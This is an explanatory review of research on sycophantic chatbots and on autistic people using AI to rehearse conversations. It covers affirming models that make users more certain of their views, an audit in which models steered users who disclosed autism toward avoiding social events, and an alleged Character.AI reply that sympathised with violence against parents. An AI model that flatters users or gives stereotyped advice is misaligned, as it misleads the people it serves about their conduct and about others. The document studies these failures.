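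Three of the models were also trained the same way on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so the training process itself did not cause the warm models' extra errors. However, the warm style included validating language as well as empathy and informality, so the training may have taught some agreement directly. The study also tested facts rather than social judgments. Still, it gives developers a reason to test a friendly coach on users who sound discouraged, since people rehearsing difficult conversations often feel that way.

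Agreement may also make people more certain of what they already think. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare with a chatbot. Brief conversations with an affirming chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. Participants considered the affirming chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased.

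To separate the effect of facts from that of approval, the third experiment used some versions of the chatbot that supplied facts about the topic and others that only validated the user or disagreed (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). One-sided facts caused most of the change in attitudes, whereas validation made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits Batista and Griffiths's proposal that a person grows more confident because the chatbot supplies biased evidence. For conversation practice, it implies that a coach who says "most people like being asked again" may mislead more than one who says "well done".

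Participants who talked with an affirming chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Someone who hopes to get better at responding to other people's feelings could mistake this for real improvement. But the effect may not last or may depend on the topic. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the affirming chatbot did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person than people who used the neutral one.

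### Several weeks with a chatbot

In that trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 adults in the United States to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, often about possibly unwise actions such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

At the end of the experiment, people with the affirming chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with others and felt no less understood by them. But the gap between how understood they felt by the chatbot and by people had narrowed, which statistically accounted for part of the lower satisfaction. The gap between how inclined they were to ask AI for advice and to ask friends and family also narrowed.

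The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. Still, it suggests that someone might speak just as well but enjoy other people's company a little less, a risk that a test of conversation skills would miss. Certainty did not increase from session to session, although users of the affirming chatbot increasingly felt that it understood them.

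Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Everyone was supposed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Overall, participants became very slightly less lonely but socialized very slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year or other events could explain both changes.

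People who used the chatbot for longer ended up lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more. Although the trial was randomized, participants chose how long to talk, so this finding is only a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonely, or people who are becoming lonelier may talk to a chatbot for longer. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people with the engaging voice reported less emotional dependence than people who typed, although this advantage disappeared with heavier use. The trial did not compare more and less affirming chatbots. Four of its 11 authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

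Studies of companion apps also give mixed results. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who used a companion were less lonely afterwards than a control group on four of the seven days, but loneliness fell in the control group too. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 Character.AI users for about a year and linked sustained companionship to less contact with people and lower wellbeing. The study did not randomly assign people to use the app, and almost two-thirds of its 1,182 initial participants did not complete the second survey. These results are a reason to monitor how much time someone spends practising, but they can't show how much is too much.

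### Whether newer chatbots are less sycophantic

Most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested in 2025 are now old. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through both the public apps and the developer interfaces that researchers normally use. The apps were generally more sycophantic, possibly because companies add instructions and other features to make them supportive. In the most extreme case, the odds of a sycophantic answer were 7.56 times higher in the app.

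Tests through developer interfaces may therefore underestimate how much approval ordinary users get. DeepSeek was the one large exception. Klem and Peters gave the models 1,000 conflicts, each told once from each side, and DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82.3 percent of pairs through its developer interface but in only 43 percent in its app.

Presenting the same conflict from each person's side tests flattery better than the forum posts alone. A model that guessed at random would clear both people only a quarter of the time, and one that consistently sided with the same person would never clear both. However, the models had to label each narrator either "at fault" or "not at fault", so a model that applied a lenient standard to both people would also clear them and look sycophantic.

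Klem and Peters also scored whether answers validated the user, softened criticism or accepted the user's account. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) shows that such scores go up when researchers rewrite a person's reply to sound more open to the other side without changing its verdict. A coach could therefore get a worse score for telling an autistic user kindly that she had hurt a colleague than for telling her bluntly. For practice, it matters more whether the coach's verdict depends on what she did than how kindly the coach says it.

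Recent models still flatter users, but the evidence does not suggest that they are bound to get worse. Klem and Peters describe an earlier study in which GPT-5 praised users much less than GPT-4o did. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 models from 17 companies on the opening messages from their experiment and found no rise in sycophancy over time.

Cheng and colleagues are more pessimistic because people prefer affirming chatbots, which gives companies little reason to change them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6 percent chose the affirming one. They said it understood them best, but did not say its advice was the most useful. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated a highly sycophantic assistant 4.47 out of 5 for respect and an objective one 3.66. Their ratings of the ordinary assistant did not differ significantly from their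 ratings of the sycophantic versions.

People may want about as much approval from chatbots as they already get. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. How much approval people want may also depend on why they are using a program. Most autistic participants in the trials of VR-JIT and Noora enjoyed programs that corrected them, perhaps because they had come to practise rather than to be told they were right.

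### Applying the results to autistic people who practise

These experiments mostly measured how people judged a past conflict, not how they expected a stranger to react, so they do not test the claim that learners treat a chatbot's warm replies as a sample of how people respond. An autistic woman may feel entirely justified in having told a colleague that his plan won't work and still expect him to be annoyed. Approval could therefore change her expectations less than it changes her sense of being right. It could also change her expectations more, because she remembers what happened in the meeting but has little to go on when she imagines talking to someone new.

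The effects of a single conversation are also a poor predictor of the effects of months of rehearsal. Repeated approval might have a growing effect, particularly if the user stops asking friends for their opinions. Or she might learn how readily the chatbot approves and start to discount its approval. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, AI advice moved people who used AI at least weekly further from their initial leanings than it moved less frequent users. That suggests discounting, but the experiment compared different people rather than following the same people as they gained experience.

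None of the experiments was designed to study autistic people or reported their results separately. Some autistic people probably took part, but too few to reveal a difference even if the researchers had identified them. Cheng and colleagues found similar effects across the personality traits and demographic groups they measured, which is a reason not to dismiss the risk for autistic users, but not evidence that they are more suggestible.

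Autistic users' circumstances could make the effect larger or smaller. Someone with nobody to ask about an awkward exchange has fewer chances to find out that the chatbot was wrong, but the three-week trial did not find stronger effects among people with weaker social networks. Some autistic users warn each other that ChatGPT tends to agree, and those who distrust its approval may be less affected than the average participant. A chatbot may also answer differently if a user mentions being autistic, so the approval they receive may differ from that in these experiments.

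The same shift in judgment could also help one person and harm another. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to repair a relationship by combining agreement with three statements: that the person should apologize, do something to make things better, and change aspects of themselves. They treat lower agreement as a loss, which is probably right for an autistic person who has insulted a friend. But an autistic person who apologizes whenever a conversation goes badly and already hides much of her natural behavior could benefit from feeling less need to change herself.

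## How autistic people use general chatbots, and how the chatbots answer

Many autistic people were asking ChatGPT about awkward conversations before anyone had tested whether this helped. Their accounts show what they want from a chatbot, though not whether its advice works. Researchers have also asked chatbots the same questions with and without mentioning autism, and the answers often differed considerably.

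### GPT-4 against a disguised human

Jang and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic workers about their difficulties and also had them ask two advisers, named Paprika and Pepper, questions from their own jobs. Paprika was a chatbot running on GPT-4, then one of the most capable models. Pepper was a graduate student with three years of work experience, who typed the answers. The researchers told participants that both were chatbots so that they wouldn't hold back criticism to spare a person's feelings.

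Nine of the 11 preferred GPT-4. On seven-point scales, participants gave it an average of 5.75 for helpfulness and 6.05 for how well it understood them, compared with 4.20 and 4.75 for the student. The speed and length of GPT-4's answers probably don't explain the difference. After the first six participants, the researchers delayed its answers and limited their length to match the student's. The remaining five still rated GPT-4 far more helpful (5.67 against 3.44).

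Participants liked GPT-4's immediate answers, numbered lists, detail and polite tone. "It's awfully earnest, and I don't get that a lot," one said. The student often asked follow-up questions before advising, which put off seven participants, whereas GPT-4 tended to guess the missing details. Four participants worried about those guesses, with good reason, because an adviser who doesn't ask may not find out that the coworker has already made excuses four times.

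A counsellor who runs a job-training program for autistic students then read the conversations. She thought much of GPT-4's advice was good, and some was exactly what she would have said. But she noticed that the advice tended to assume difficult conversations would go well. When one participant asked how to request adjustments at work, for example, the counsellor worried about what would happen if the supervisor refused. Such advice could mislead users by preparing them only for agreement, much like a rehearsal partner who always says yes.

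The counsellor also found some of the advice too vague to use. GPT-4 suggested being "approachable", which she said an autistic person might not know how to do. It told another participant to embrace their unique qualities, but she knew of people whose unique qualities had caused problems at work. When a veterinary assistant asked about a confrontation, GPT-4 advised always putting the patient's wellbeing and satisfaction first. The counsellor thought this could push the veterinary assistant into overwork.

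Participants rated how the advice felt within minutes of getting it, while the counsellor judged how it might work out. Nobody tried the advice at work and reported back. The study compared GPT-4 with a student, so it can't show that GPT-4 was as good as an experienced coach. One counsellor's opinion is also weak evidence against GPT-4's advice.

Seven participants said they would make such a chatbot their main source of help with communication at work. One of the two who did not prefer GPT-4 said that asking friends for advice instead showed that he respected their opinion and helped him build relationships. He would lose that benefit by asking a chatbot, even though its advice might be equally good.

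### What autistic users write about ChatGPT

Ma and colleagues studied a much larger group by searching Reddit, X and Tumblr for posts from January 2023 to September 2025 that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. They found 6,013 posts, used a language model to remove about a third as irrelevant, and analyzed the remaining 3,984. They gave each benefit or risk a short label, then grouped the labels into themes.

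| Theme | Number of labels |
|---|---|
| Benefits: translating between autistic and non-autistic communication | 86 |
| Benefits: starting and organizing tasks | 58 |
| Benefits: exploring or confirming an autistic identity | 50 |
| Benefits: managing emotions | 45 |
| Risks: reinforcing delusional thinking | 18 |
| Risks: automated masking | 16 |
| Risks: conflict with the user's sense of justice | 16 |

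The numbers are counts of labels rather than people, so we can't conclude from them that benefits were almost five times as common as harms. They do show that autistic people use ChatGPT for much more than conversation practice. Ma and colleagues list scripting and simulating difficult conversations as one use within the translation theme, but do not count it separately.

Chatbots can also reword what users want to say to others. One user wanted to tell a colleague that they had written three times in a week and received only a vague reply. ChatGPT turned this into a neutral message asking the colleague to take the lead on the problem. The new email was probably better, but having a chatbot rewrite a message is different from practice. The user might learn from comparing the two versions, or might just send the new one and need the same help next time.

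Other users paste in messages they have received and ask what the sender meant. One asks ChatGPT to help detect manipulation. This could help someone who is being exploited, but ChatGPT has only the text the user pastes in, and chatbots tend to agree with the user. If ChatGPT wrongly agrees that a colleague's clumsy message was manipulative, the user may come to expect hostility.

Users who turn to ChatGPT for emotional support value its patience. One wrote to it when overwhelmed at a public pool and said it helped. Another used it to avoid overburdening loved ones. Someone close to a meltdown mainly needs to calm down, and may not need their behaviour assessed at that moment. A chatbot that stays kind whatever the user says is therefore less of a problem in a crisis than in a lesson.

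ChatGPT also helped some users understand themselves. One had it write a questionnaire based on the official diagnostic criteria and became certain they were autistic. Another said they found out they were autistic through ChatGPT, and that a professional diagnosed them a year later. The first user may be right too, but a chatbot that readily agrees might have encouraged the same conclusion in someone who was not autistic. One user, for example, reported getting ChatGPT to agree that it was itself "autism-adjacent".

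Ma and colleagues warn that this agreeableness can reinforce delusions, but the posts they quote on the subject are mostly warnings not to use ChatGPT for diagnosis, which is a much milder concern. Ma and colleagues also attribute the danger to autistic users' inability to tell emotional validation from factual confirmation. The quoted posts don't support such a general claim, because the users who warned others about ChatGPT's agreeableness were making that distinction themselves.

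There is more direct testimony about automated masking, in which people use the chatbot to make their messages sound non-autistic. The user who called this "the ultimate masking" began by asking for occasional help and ended up unable to send an email without it. That is nearly the opposite of what someone rehearsing a lunch invitation hopes for, which is to manage eventually without the chatbot.

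Some users gave up ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to conversation, such as its environmental impact or its use of other people's work. One of them acknowledged that it could make life easier for autistic people who struggle to interact.

These posts don't show how common any of the experiences are. Ma and colleagues could not check that the writers were autistic or that they had written the posts without AI. People with strong opinions are more likely to post, and people who cannot write fluently hardly appear. The posts are better evidence of the range of uses, including several that designers of conversation coaches might not have thought of.

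### A companion app as a training ground

Elías López, the data analyst who practises on Paradot, gives a fuller account of rehearsing with a partner that agrees with everything. Scientific American interviewed him before the Noora trial had any results. In the same article, the psychologist Catherine Lord complained that there were no real data showing that AI apps benefit autistic users. The trial has since provided some data for a coach, but it provides little evidence about companion apps, which work very differently.

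Paradot lets users adjust an avatar's personality, including its "emotional stability", so a user might be able to create a moodier partner. López, however, found his own avatars predictable. He says the predictability "breaks the bubble" when an avatar flirts with him and he gets too absorbed. This suggests he knows not to treat the avatars' reactions as a guide to how people behave.

López could also compare the avatars with his friends and colleagues, which a user who talks only to the app cannot do. Valentina Pitardi, a marketing researcher who studies companion apps, warns of "an algorithm dressed up as a human telling you that you're right", which might push people toward bad choices. Lord worries that companion apps could leave a user more isolated if no trained therapist is involved.

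### How an audit measures the effect of saying "I am autistic"

Users can rarely tell how a chatbot would have answered if they had described themselves differently. An audit can find out, because researchers can send the same question thousands of times and change one detail. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested what happens when the detail is autism. Their method had six steps:

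1. They collected 12 stereotypes of autistic people from earlier research, for example that they are introverted, obsessive, dangerous or uninterested in romance.
2. For each stereotype, they wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options.
3. Six language models each wrote 20 variations on every dilemma, which gave 120 scenarios per stereotype.
4. To check that the scenarios were relevant to the stereotype, the researchers told the models that the user had the trait, or had its opposite, and looked for a change in the advice.
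5. They sent the same scenarios with a statement that the user was autistic, and again with no such statement.
6. They compared the changes caused by mentioning autism with those caused by mentioning the trait.

Each model answered all four versions of each scenario ten times. Multiplying twelve stereotypes, 120 scenarios, four versions, six models and ten repetitions gives 345,600 answers, which matches the roughly 345,000 that Wohn and colleagues report.

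In the dilemma for introversion, coworkers invite the user out for drinks, but the user feels drained after a long day. The model had to choose whether the user should decline and rest or join them and bond with the team, and give a reason.

When the user did not mention autism, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, recommended declining in 186 of 1,200 answers (16 percent) to scenarios of this kind. When the user said they were autistic, it recommended declining in 892 (74 percent). Wohn and colleagues report this as a gap of 0.79, which is the difference between the two percentages divided by the larger one, not a change of 79 percentage points.

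Five of the six models were more likely to advise declining when the user mentioned autism than when the user mentioned introversion, and the sixth was equally likely to. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the five, recommended declining 56 percent of the time when the user claimed to be introverted, shy or something similar. These five models treated autistic users as if they were even less interested in company than people who called themselves introverted.

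### The shift toward caution

Wohn and colleagues found clear shifts in four kinds of situation. The table combines their counts for all six models and shows how often the models recommended the more cautious option.

| Cautious option | Autism not mentioned | User says they are autistic | Largest change in one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline a social event | 35% | 74% | 16% to 74% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
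| Avoid confronting someone | 36% | 43% | 35% to 48% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Choose a favourite over something new | 42% | 82% | 24% to 79% (Llama 4 Scout) |
| Stay single for now | 34% | 46% | 49% to 69% (Llama 4 Scout) |

The effects on social events and new experiences are very large, with the models going from usually recommending the more adventurous option to usually recommending the cautious one. The effect on confrontation is much smaller, and one model, GPT-4o mini, moved slightly the other way. The statistical tests treated all the answers as independent, although each group of ten came from the same scenario. The large shifts would almost certainly still be significant under a test that accounted for this grouping, but the smaller ones are less certain.

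Mentioning autism made little difference to whether the models advised someone to attempt a difficult problem, give a friend an honest opinion or point out a coworker's mistake, so the models did not treat the user as less capable in general.

Mentioning autism did sometimes affect advice about comforting people. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised sending an upset friend to a therapist, instead of offering comfort, in 47 percent of answers when autism wasn't mentioned and 61 percent when it was. Two other models shifted in the same direction and three hardly changed. Someone who had spent a month practising sympathetic replies with Noora could therefore ask a general assistant about a friend's breakup and be told to leave the comforting to a professional.

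Stereotypes explain only some of these changes, as Wohn and colleagues acknowledge. They used confrontation to test for the stereotype that autistic people are dangerous. Three of the six models became more likely to recommend confrontation when the user claimed to be dangerous or intimidating, but mentioning autism generally made them less likely to. The advice may instead reflect an assumption that autistic people are vulnerable, or that an argument would be especially stressful for them.

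Their other explanation is sycophancy, in which the model gives the advice an autistic person would supposedly want to hear. In the drinks dilemma, the user complains of feeling drained, so advice to stay home fits that complaint. But users who made the same complaint without mentioning autism usually got advice to go. The models seem to have given the complaint more weight when it came from an autistic person.

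The audit can't show which advice was better, because Wohn and colleagues did not ask autistic people, coaches or friends to solve the same dilemmas for comparison. The answers also don't have to be identical for users who do and don't say they are autistic. A noisy bar after a long day may be much harder on someone who is sensitive to sound, and a user who mentions being autistic presumably expects it to matter. The problem is that the models applied the same assumption to people who might have wanted very different things.

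### Supportive or infantilizing?

Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic adults, aged 22 to 65, about their reactions to the changes. The first author, who is autistic and told participants so, showed each of them three charts from the audit and three pairs of longer answers, one in each pair written with a mention of autism and one without.

Participants disagreed, sometimes about the same answer. One was furious at advice not to ask someone out and said it "could have really negative effects on the person", while another thought the advice made some sense in that situation. A third objected to the caution: "It's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." A fourth appreciated the cautious advice and did not want a chatbot to push them into something that would lead to burnout.

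Some participants had mixed views about caution. The participant who saw some sense in the dating advice was also among three who found the tone of some answers infantilizing. Others thought an answer was helpful in one situation and patronizing in another. This is a serious problem for any chatbot that tries to infer from the word "autistic" how much encouragement a user needs.

Some participants also noticed that the chatbots' advice could encourage masking. One pointed to examples in which a chatbot praised non-autistic users for standing out but urged autistic users to blend in, and said the answers read "like neurotypical advice for autistics". A chatbot can therefore accept an autistic person's wish to stay home but discourage them from behaving autistically when they go out.

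Participants often viewed the model's answers more favourably after reading its reasons. One had expected the reasoning to be condescending and was pleasantly surprised that it mentioned the autistic person's comfort. The recommendation had not changed, but a considerate explanation can make poor advice more acceptable. A model's stated reason is also not necessarily what produced its answer.

Despite their criticisms, most participants said they would tell a chatbot they were autistic if they asked it for advice about other people. Many liked the more specific, step-by-step answers they saw after disclosure. One decided during the interview to tell ChatGPT right afterward. Another suggested asking every question with and without mentioning autism and comparing the answers. Several recommended describing a relevant trait instead of giving the diagnosis. For example, someone asking whether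 to go for drinks would give the chatbot more relevant information by writing "I find loud bars exhausting" than by writing "I am autistic".

These interviews show that autistic people can react to the same advice in opposite ways, but a sample of 11 is too small to tell which reaction is more common. The researchers had also chosen the example answers to illustrate their findings. Two of the sharpest critics never used chatbots, so they were judging a few selected answers rather than the experience of relying on a chatbot.

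### When approval reduces real practice

So far, the main worry about affirming chatbots has been that they teach users to expect too much approval from people. The audit suggests another risk, that a chatbot may approve of a user's wish to avoid people, leaving the user with fewer real conversations. This can happen even when the chatbot sounds kind and respectful and nothing in its advice is false.

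Suppose the woman who wants to have lunch with her coworker gets ten social invitations, and each time tells a chatbot that she is autistic and tired and asks whether to go. If she followed the average advice in the audit, she would accept two or three of them, compared with six or seven if she didn't mention autism.

Fewer conversations would also slow the correction of false expectations. In the earlier worked example, the learner needed more than five months of real encounters to unlearn her false optimism. If cautious advice reduced her encounters in the same proportion as in the audit, she would need more than a year. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how two kinds of approval can reinforce each other. Cautious advice keeps her from meeting the people who could correct the false impression she got from friendly rehearsals.

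A fearful learner could lose even more. If a chatbot tells her she can skip a lunch she dreads, she may feel relieved but stay just as afraid, because she never finds out whether it would have gone badly.

A chatbot should not always tell autistic people to go out. Someone who has already been to three events that week may badly need a quiet evening, and she should not exhaust herself for the sake of practice. A good adviser would ask whether she is tired or afraid, how often she has declined invitations recently, and whether she would like to know these coworkers better. The models in the audit had to choose between two options without asking any questions.

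### Older models and a related simulation

These shifts may be larger or smaller in current chatbots, because newer models have replaced all six that Wohn and colleagues tested (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3). Several of the six were small, cheap versions even when new. The tests of newer chatbots described earlier measured how readily they took the user's side, not whether they gave autistic users different advice. A model could flatter people less in general and still be too quick to advise an autistic person to stay home.

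The format was also artificial, because real users can explain their circumstances and ask for more detail, and chatbots can discuss both options before recommending one. One interviewee thought the longer answers were more helpful than harmful but saw bias in the forced choices. Repeating the audit with current models, real questions and ordinary answers would show how much of the problem remains.

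In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini play four characters, one of them autistic, working together on a task. They then interviewed each character. They ran 30 simulations with each of the four in the autistic role. The model tended to portray the autistic character as struggling and the others as responsible for accommodating them.

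This may matter for rehearsal because general assistants also play the other person in role-plays. If a user mentions being autistic and the simulated coworker then becomes unusually patient and accommodating, the user will get an overly favorable impression of how coworkers behave. Park and colleagues did not test this, since their characters talked only to each other. They also used GPT-4o mini, which is an old model. Running the same role-play with and without a mention of autism would be an easy way to check.

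### Lawsuits over companion chatbots

Individual cases can reveal harms that an audit would miss, such as harm to a vulnerable teenager who talks to a companion app for months. In December 2024, two Texas families sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI. The complaint described one family's 17-year-old son as autistic. His parents alleged that he had become withdrawn and aggressive after he started using the app, and that when he complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot expressed sympathy with children who turn violent against their parents.

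If that happened, the chatbot failed to separate a feeling from an action. It could have sympathized with a teenager's frustration about screen time without suggesting that violence was understandable. These are still allegations. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle a group of lawsuits from families, including in Texas, but a settlement does not establish what a chatbot said or whether it changed a child's behaviour.

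Even a proven case would not show how common the harm is. Estimating the risk from lawsuits also requires knowing how many autistic people use an app and what happens to those not involved in the lawsuits. Suppose ten families proved that an app had harmed their autistic children. That would be one known case per 1,000 users if 10,000 autistic children used the app, but one per 100,000 if a million did. The true rate would be higher if other families had not noticed the harm or had not come forward.

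Cause is also hard to establish, because a teenager who is already withdrawing from his family may use an app more. Still, one well-documented case would refute a company's claim that its chatbot could never respond in a certain way, and justify testing how often it does.

### The loss of Moxie

Autistic children also lost a practice partner when the American company Embodied ran out of money. Embodied sold Moxie, a small $799 robot that Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* describes as made specifically with autistic children in mind. Moxie used a language model to hold open-ended conversations, according to Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*.

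Moxie could not work without Embodied's online service. In 2024, four years after the robot's release, Embodied announced that it was closing. *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* (heise online) reports that a prospective backer had pulled out at short notice, and that families had only days before their robots would stop working.

Some children were distraught. *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (Rowlands, 2026) summarizes a report by Sara Harrison for MIT Technology Review that quotes parents' posts from the time. One parent wrote, "My autistic child is devastated." Another hoped the company would allow a couple of days to say goodbye.

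Embodied knew before the closure that children might become attached to Moxie. Its chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, had told Scientific American that children very easily came to think of the robot as a real being. The company was trying to make Moxie lively enough to keep their interest without encouraging that belief. But the qualities that made children want to practise with Moxie were likely to make losing it harder.

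Researchers have since used the closure to study how such products should end. Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) point out that companies often plan a child's introduction to a robot carefully but give much less thought to the ending. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025) examines whom the public held responsible for the children's distress and argues for shared responsibility and comprehensive regulation.

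The posts and videos about Moxie show that a practice partner can disappear for reasons unrelated to how well it works. They do not show how many autistic children suffered, or for how long. Parents whose children had lost interest in the robot months earlier had little reason to post. The posts and videos also do not show whether the children kept any social skills they had learned from it.

Autistic adults who rehearse with a general assistant may be less attached to it than a child is to a robot with a face, and they can usually switch to another one. Losing a chatbot could be more serious for the workers in Jang and colleagues' study who felt they had nobody else to ask. If it had become their main source of advice, its closure would leave them as short of help as before.

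## Design safeguards and the evidence for each

Developers could reduce many of the risks of affirming chatbots through design changes, such as letting the practice partner sometimes say no. Researchers have seldom compared a program with and without such a change, and the most informative comparison involved novice counsellors, not autistic people.

The table grades each safeguard by its evidence. "Tested" means researchers measured how people did after using it. "Inferred" means evidence about a related problem suggests it would help. "Untested" means only reasoning supports it. When a safeguard was only one part of a program, the program's results can't show how much that part contributed.

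| Safeguard | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent, specific feedback | Tested in others; tested in autistic users only as part of a program | Trial with novice counsellors; VR-JIT and Noora |
| Partner separate from the coach | Inferred | The two roles call for different replies |
| Varied reactions and graded difficulty | Tested in autistic users only as part of a program | VR-JIT and the avatar trial |
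| Polite refusal | Inferred | Research on learning and exposure therapy |
| Prompts to consider the other person's view | Inferred | Eight autistic people tried and rated one version |
| Human-checked scenarios | Tested in autistic users only as part of a program | Noora |
| Planned practice with people | Tested in autistic users only as part of a program | The avatar trial and PEERS |
| Goals and style chosen by the user | Untested | One trial plans to measure personal goals |
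| Control over how a chatbot uses a diagnosis | Inferred | The audit of advice to autistic users |
| Limits on companionship | Inferred | Correlations between heavy use and loneliness |
| Special protection for minors | Untested | Laws and individual cases |
| Notice before a service ends | Untested | The closure of Moxie |

### Practice with and without feedback

The best evidence for contingent feedback comes from CARE, a program for training counsellors by text. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 94 novices in the United States and Britain to practise on a simulated patient, with or without feedback. All had less than a year of counselling experience.

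Each session lasted 75 minutes. After a short tutorial, participants spent 10 minutes counselling a simulated man who felt lonely after the holidays. They then practised for 20 minutes with a veteran who wanted to see his children again, and finally spent 10 minutes with a young adult with family problems and low self-esteem. During the second conversation, the feedback group could read comments on every message they sent. The comments praised what worked, explained what to improve and why, and suggested another wording.

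Louie and colleagues used language models to estimate how often participants' messages showed each skill. The table gives the change from the first conversation to the last, in percentage points.

| Share of messages with | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 15.0 |
| Good reflections of what the patient said | +1.4 | +3.7 | 2.3 |
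| Good questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | 4.1 |
| Poor suggestions (fewer is better) | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.4 |

People who practised without feedback became less empathetic. The difference in empathy between them and the feedback group was fairly large (*d* = 0.72) and very unlikely to be due to chance. Louie and colleagues emphasize that only the feedback group improved significantly in reflections and questions. However, the two groups' changes did not differ significantly, so the trial doesn't establish that feedback improved those skills.

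Louie and colleagues suggest that participants learned from how the patients reacted. The patients were instructed to resist advice, and both groups gave poor advice less often by the end. But the patients responded the same way whether or not participants showed empathy, so participants without feedback had little reason to keep showing it, a weakness that affirming chatbots share.

The last patient was also less open about her feelings, which may have led participants to ask questions instead of expressing empathy. That could explain part of the decline in the group without feedback, but not the difference between the groups, because both met the same patient.

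Practice without feedback also made people more confident in skills such as listening and reflecting feelings. At first, this group ranked about 12 percentile points lower in confidence than in performance, but by the end they ranked about 6 points higher. This is the kind of false confidence that critics expect from affirming chatbots, although the shift was not significantly larger than in the feedback group.

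The trial probably favoured the feedback group somewhat. The models that scored the conversations learned from the same expert comments as the model that wrote the feedback, so this group had in effect practised the skills being scored. Nobody tested the participants with real patients or at a later date. Counselling also differs from small talk, since a counsellor is supposed to concentrate on the other person. The result is a good reason to include feedback in a conversation coach, but it can't show how much autistic users would gain.

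Feedback can also be discouraging. One participant, who received suggestions on six of seven messages, said, "It feels like nothing's ever going to be right for this AI." The participant also feared becoming a "generic text counselor", a worry that resembles autistic people's complaints about masking. Louie and colleagues propose grouping similar mistakes and showing one example of each. They also suggest checking whether the program criticizes more often than a human supervisor would. Both ideas seem sensible, particularly for autistic users who have had years of correction, but the trial tested neither.

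### A partner who can say no

CARE used one language model to play the patient and another to coach. The trial tested practice with a coach as well as a partner, but not whether the two need to be separate. If one chatbot plays both roles, its patience as a coach may make it too patient as a partner. A general assistant could reduce confusion between the roles by saying clearly when it stops playing a coworker, for example, and starts giving advice.

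The partner's reactions should also vary. VR-JIT's interviewer becomes less friendly at harder levels, and the autistic adults in the trial by Kumazaki and colleagues first used buttons that spoke for them, then their own words. Both programs had some good results, but neither team compared gradually increasing difficulty with constant difficulty. It is still unclear whether simulated refusals prepare autistic people for real ones.

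Difficult partners can be upsetting. Some of CARE's participants welcomed the patients' resistance as preparation for real work, but one found a patient "very cold" and felt discouraged. Forty percent reported at least moderate frustration with the patient in the middle conversation. Someone who rehearses invitations because people have often rejected her may find a simulated rejection much more painful than these participants, who wanted to learn counselling, found the patients' resistance. She should know in advance that the partner may refuse, decide for herself when to make the practice harder, and be able to stop.

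Refusals also need to be realistic. Another participant noticed that the patients kept rejecting suggestions, whereas most real people would eventually call one a good idea just to end the discussion. A coworker who doesn't want to have lunch may also say "Maybe some time" instead of "No". A practice partner that refuses bluntly would not prepare the learner for these indirect refusals, which are more confusing and may be more common.

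### Previewing the other person's reaction

In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the affirming chatbot rarely mentioned how the other person might see the conflict. TwIPS, a prototype texting app that runs on GPT-4, is designed to show users the other person's perspective as they text (Haroon and Dogar, 2024). Its Interpret function explains the tone and meaning of incoming messages, including sarcasm and emojis. Preview describes how the recipient will probably feel about a message before the user sends it. If Preview flags the message as blunt, Suggest offers a softer version, but the user can still send the original by pressing "Send" again.

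Haroon and Dogar tested the app with eight autistic people aged 18 to 44, recruited at a university. Four had a formal diagnosis and the other four identified themselves as autistic. In sessions of about two hours, participants first planned a birthday surprise with an imaginary friend named Ben. The researchers had written Ben's messages in advance, along with possible replies, some of them deliberately blunt. Participants then planned a trip with a version of Ben played by GPT-4, using their own words.

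Participants liked Preview. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement was 6.63 that it could help prevent misunderstandings and 5.88 that they would want it in their everyday messaging app. One said it helped her build a "mental model" of what others might find rude, so she could recognize the problem next time. Another already sent friends screenshots of her drafts for this kind of check, and found the app more convenient.

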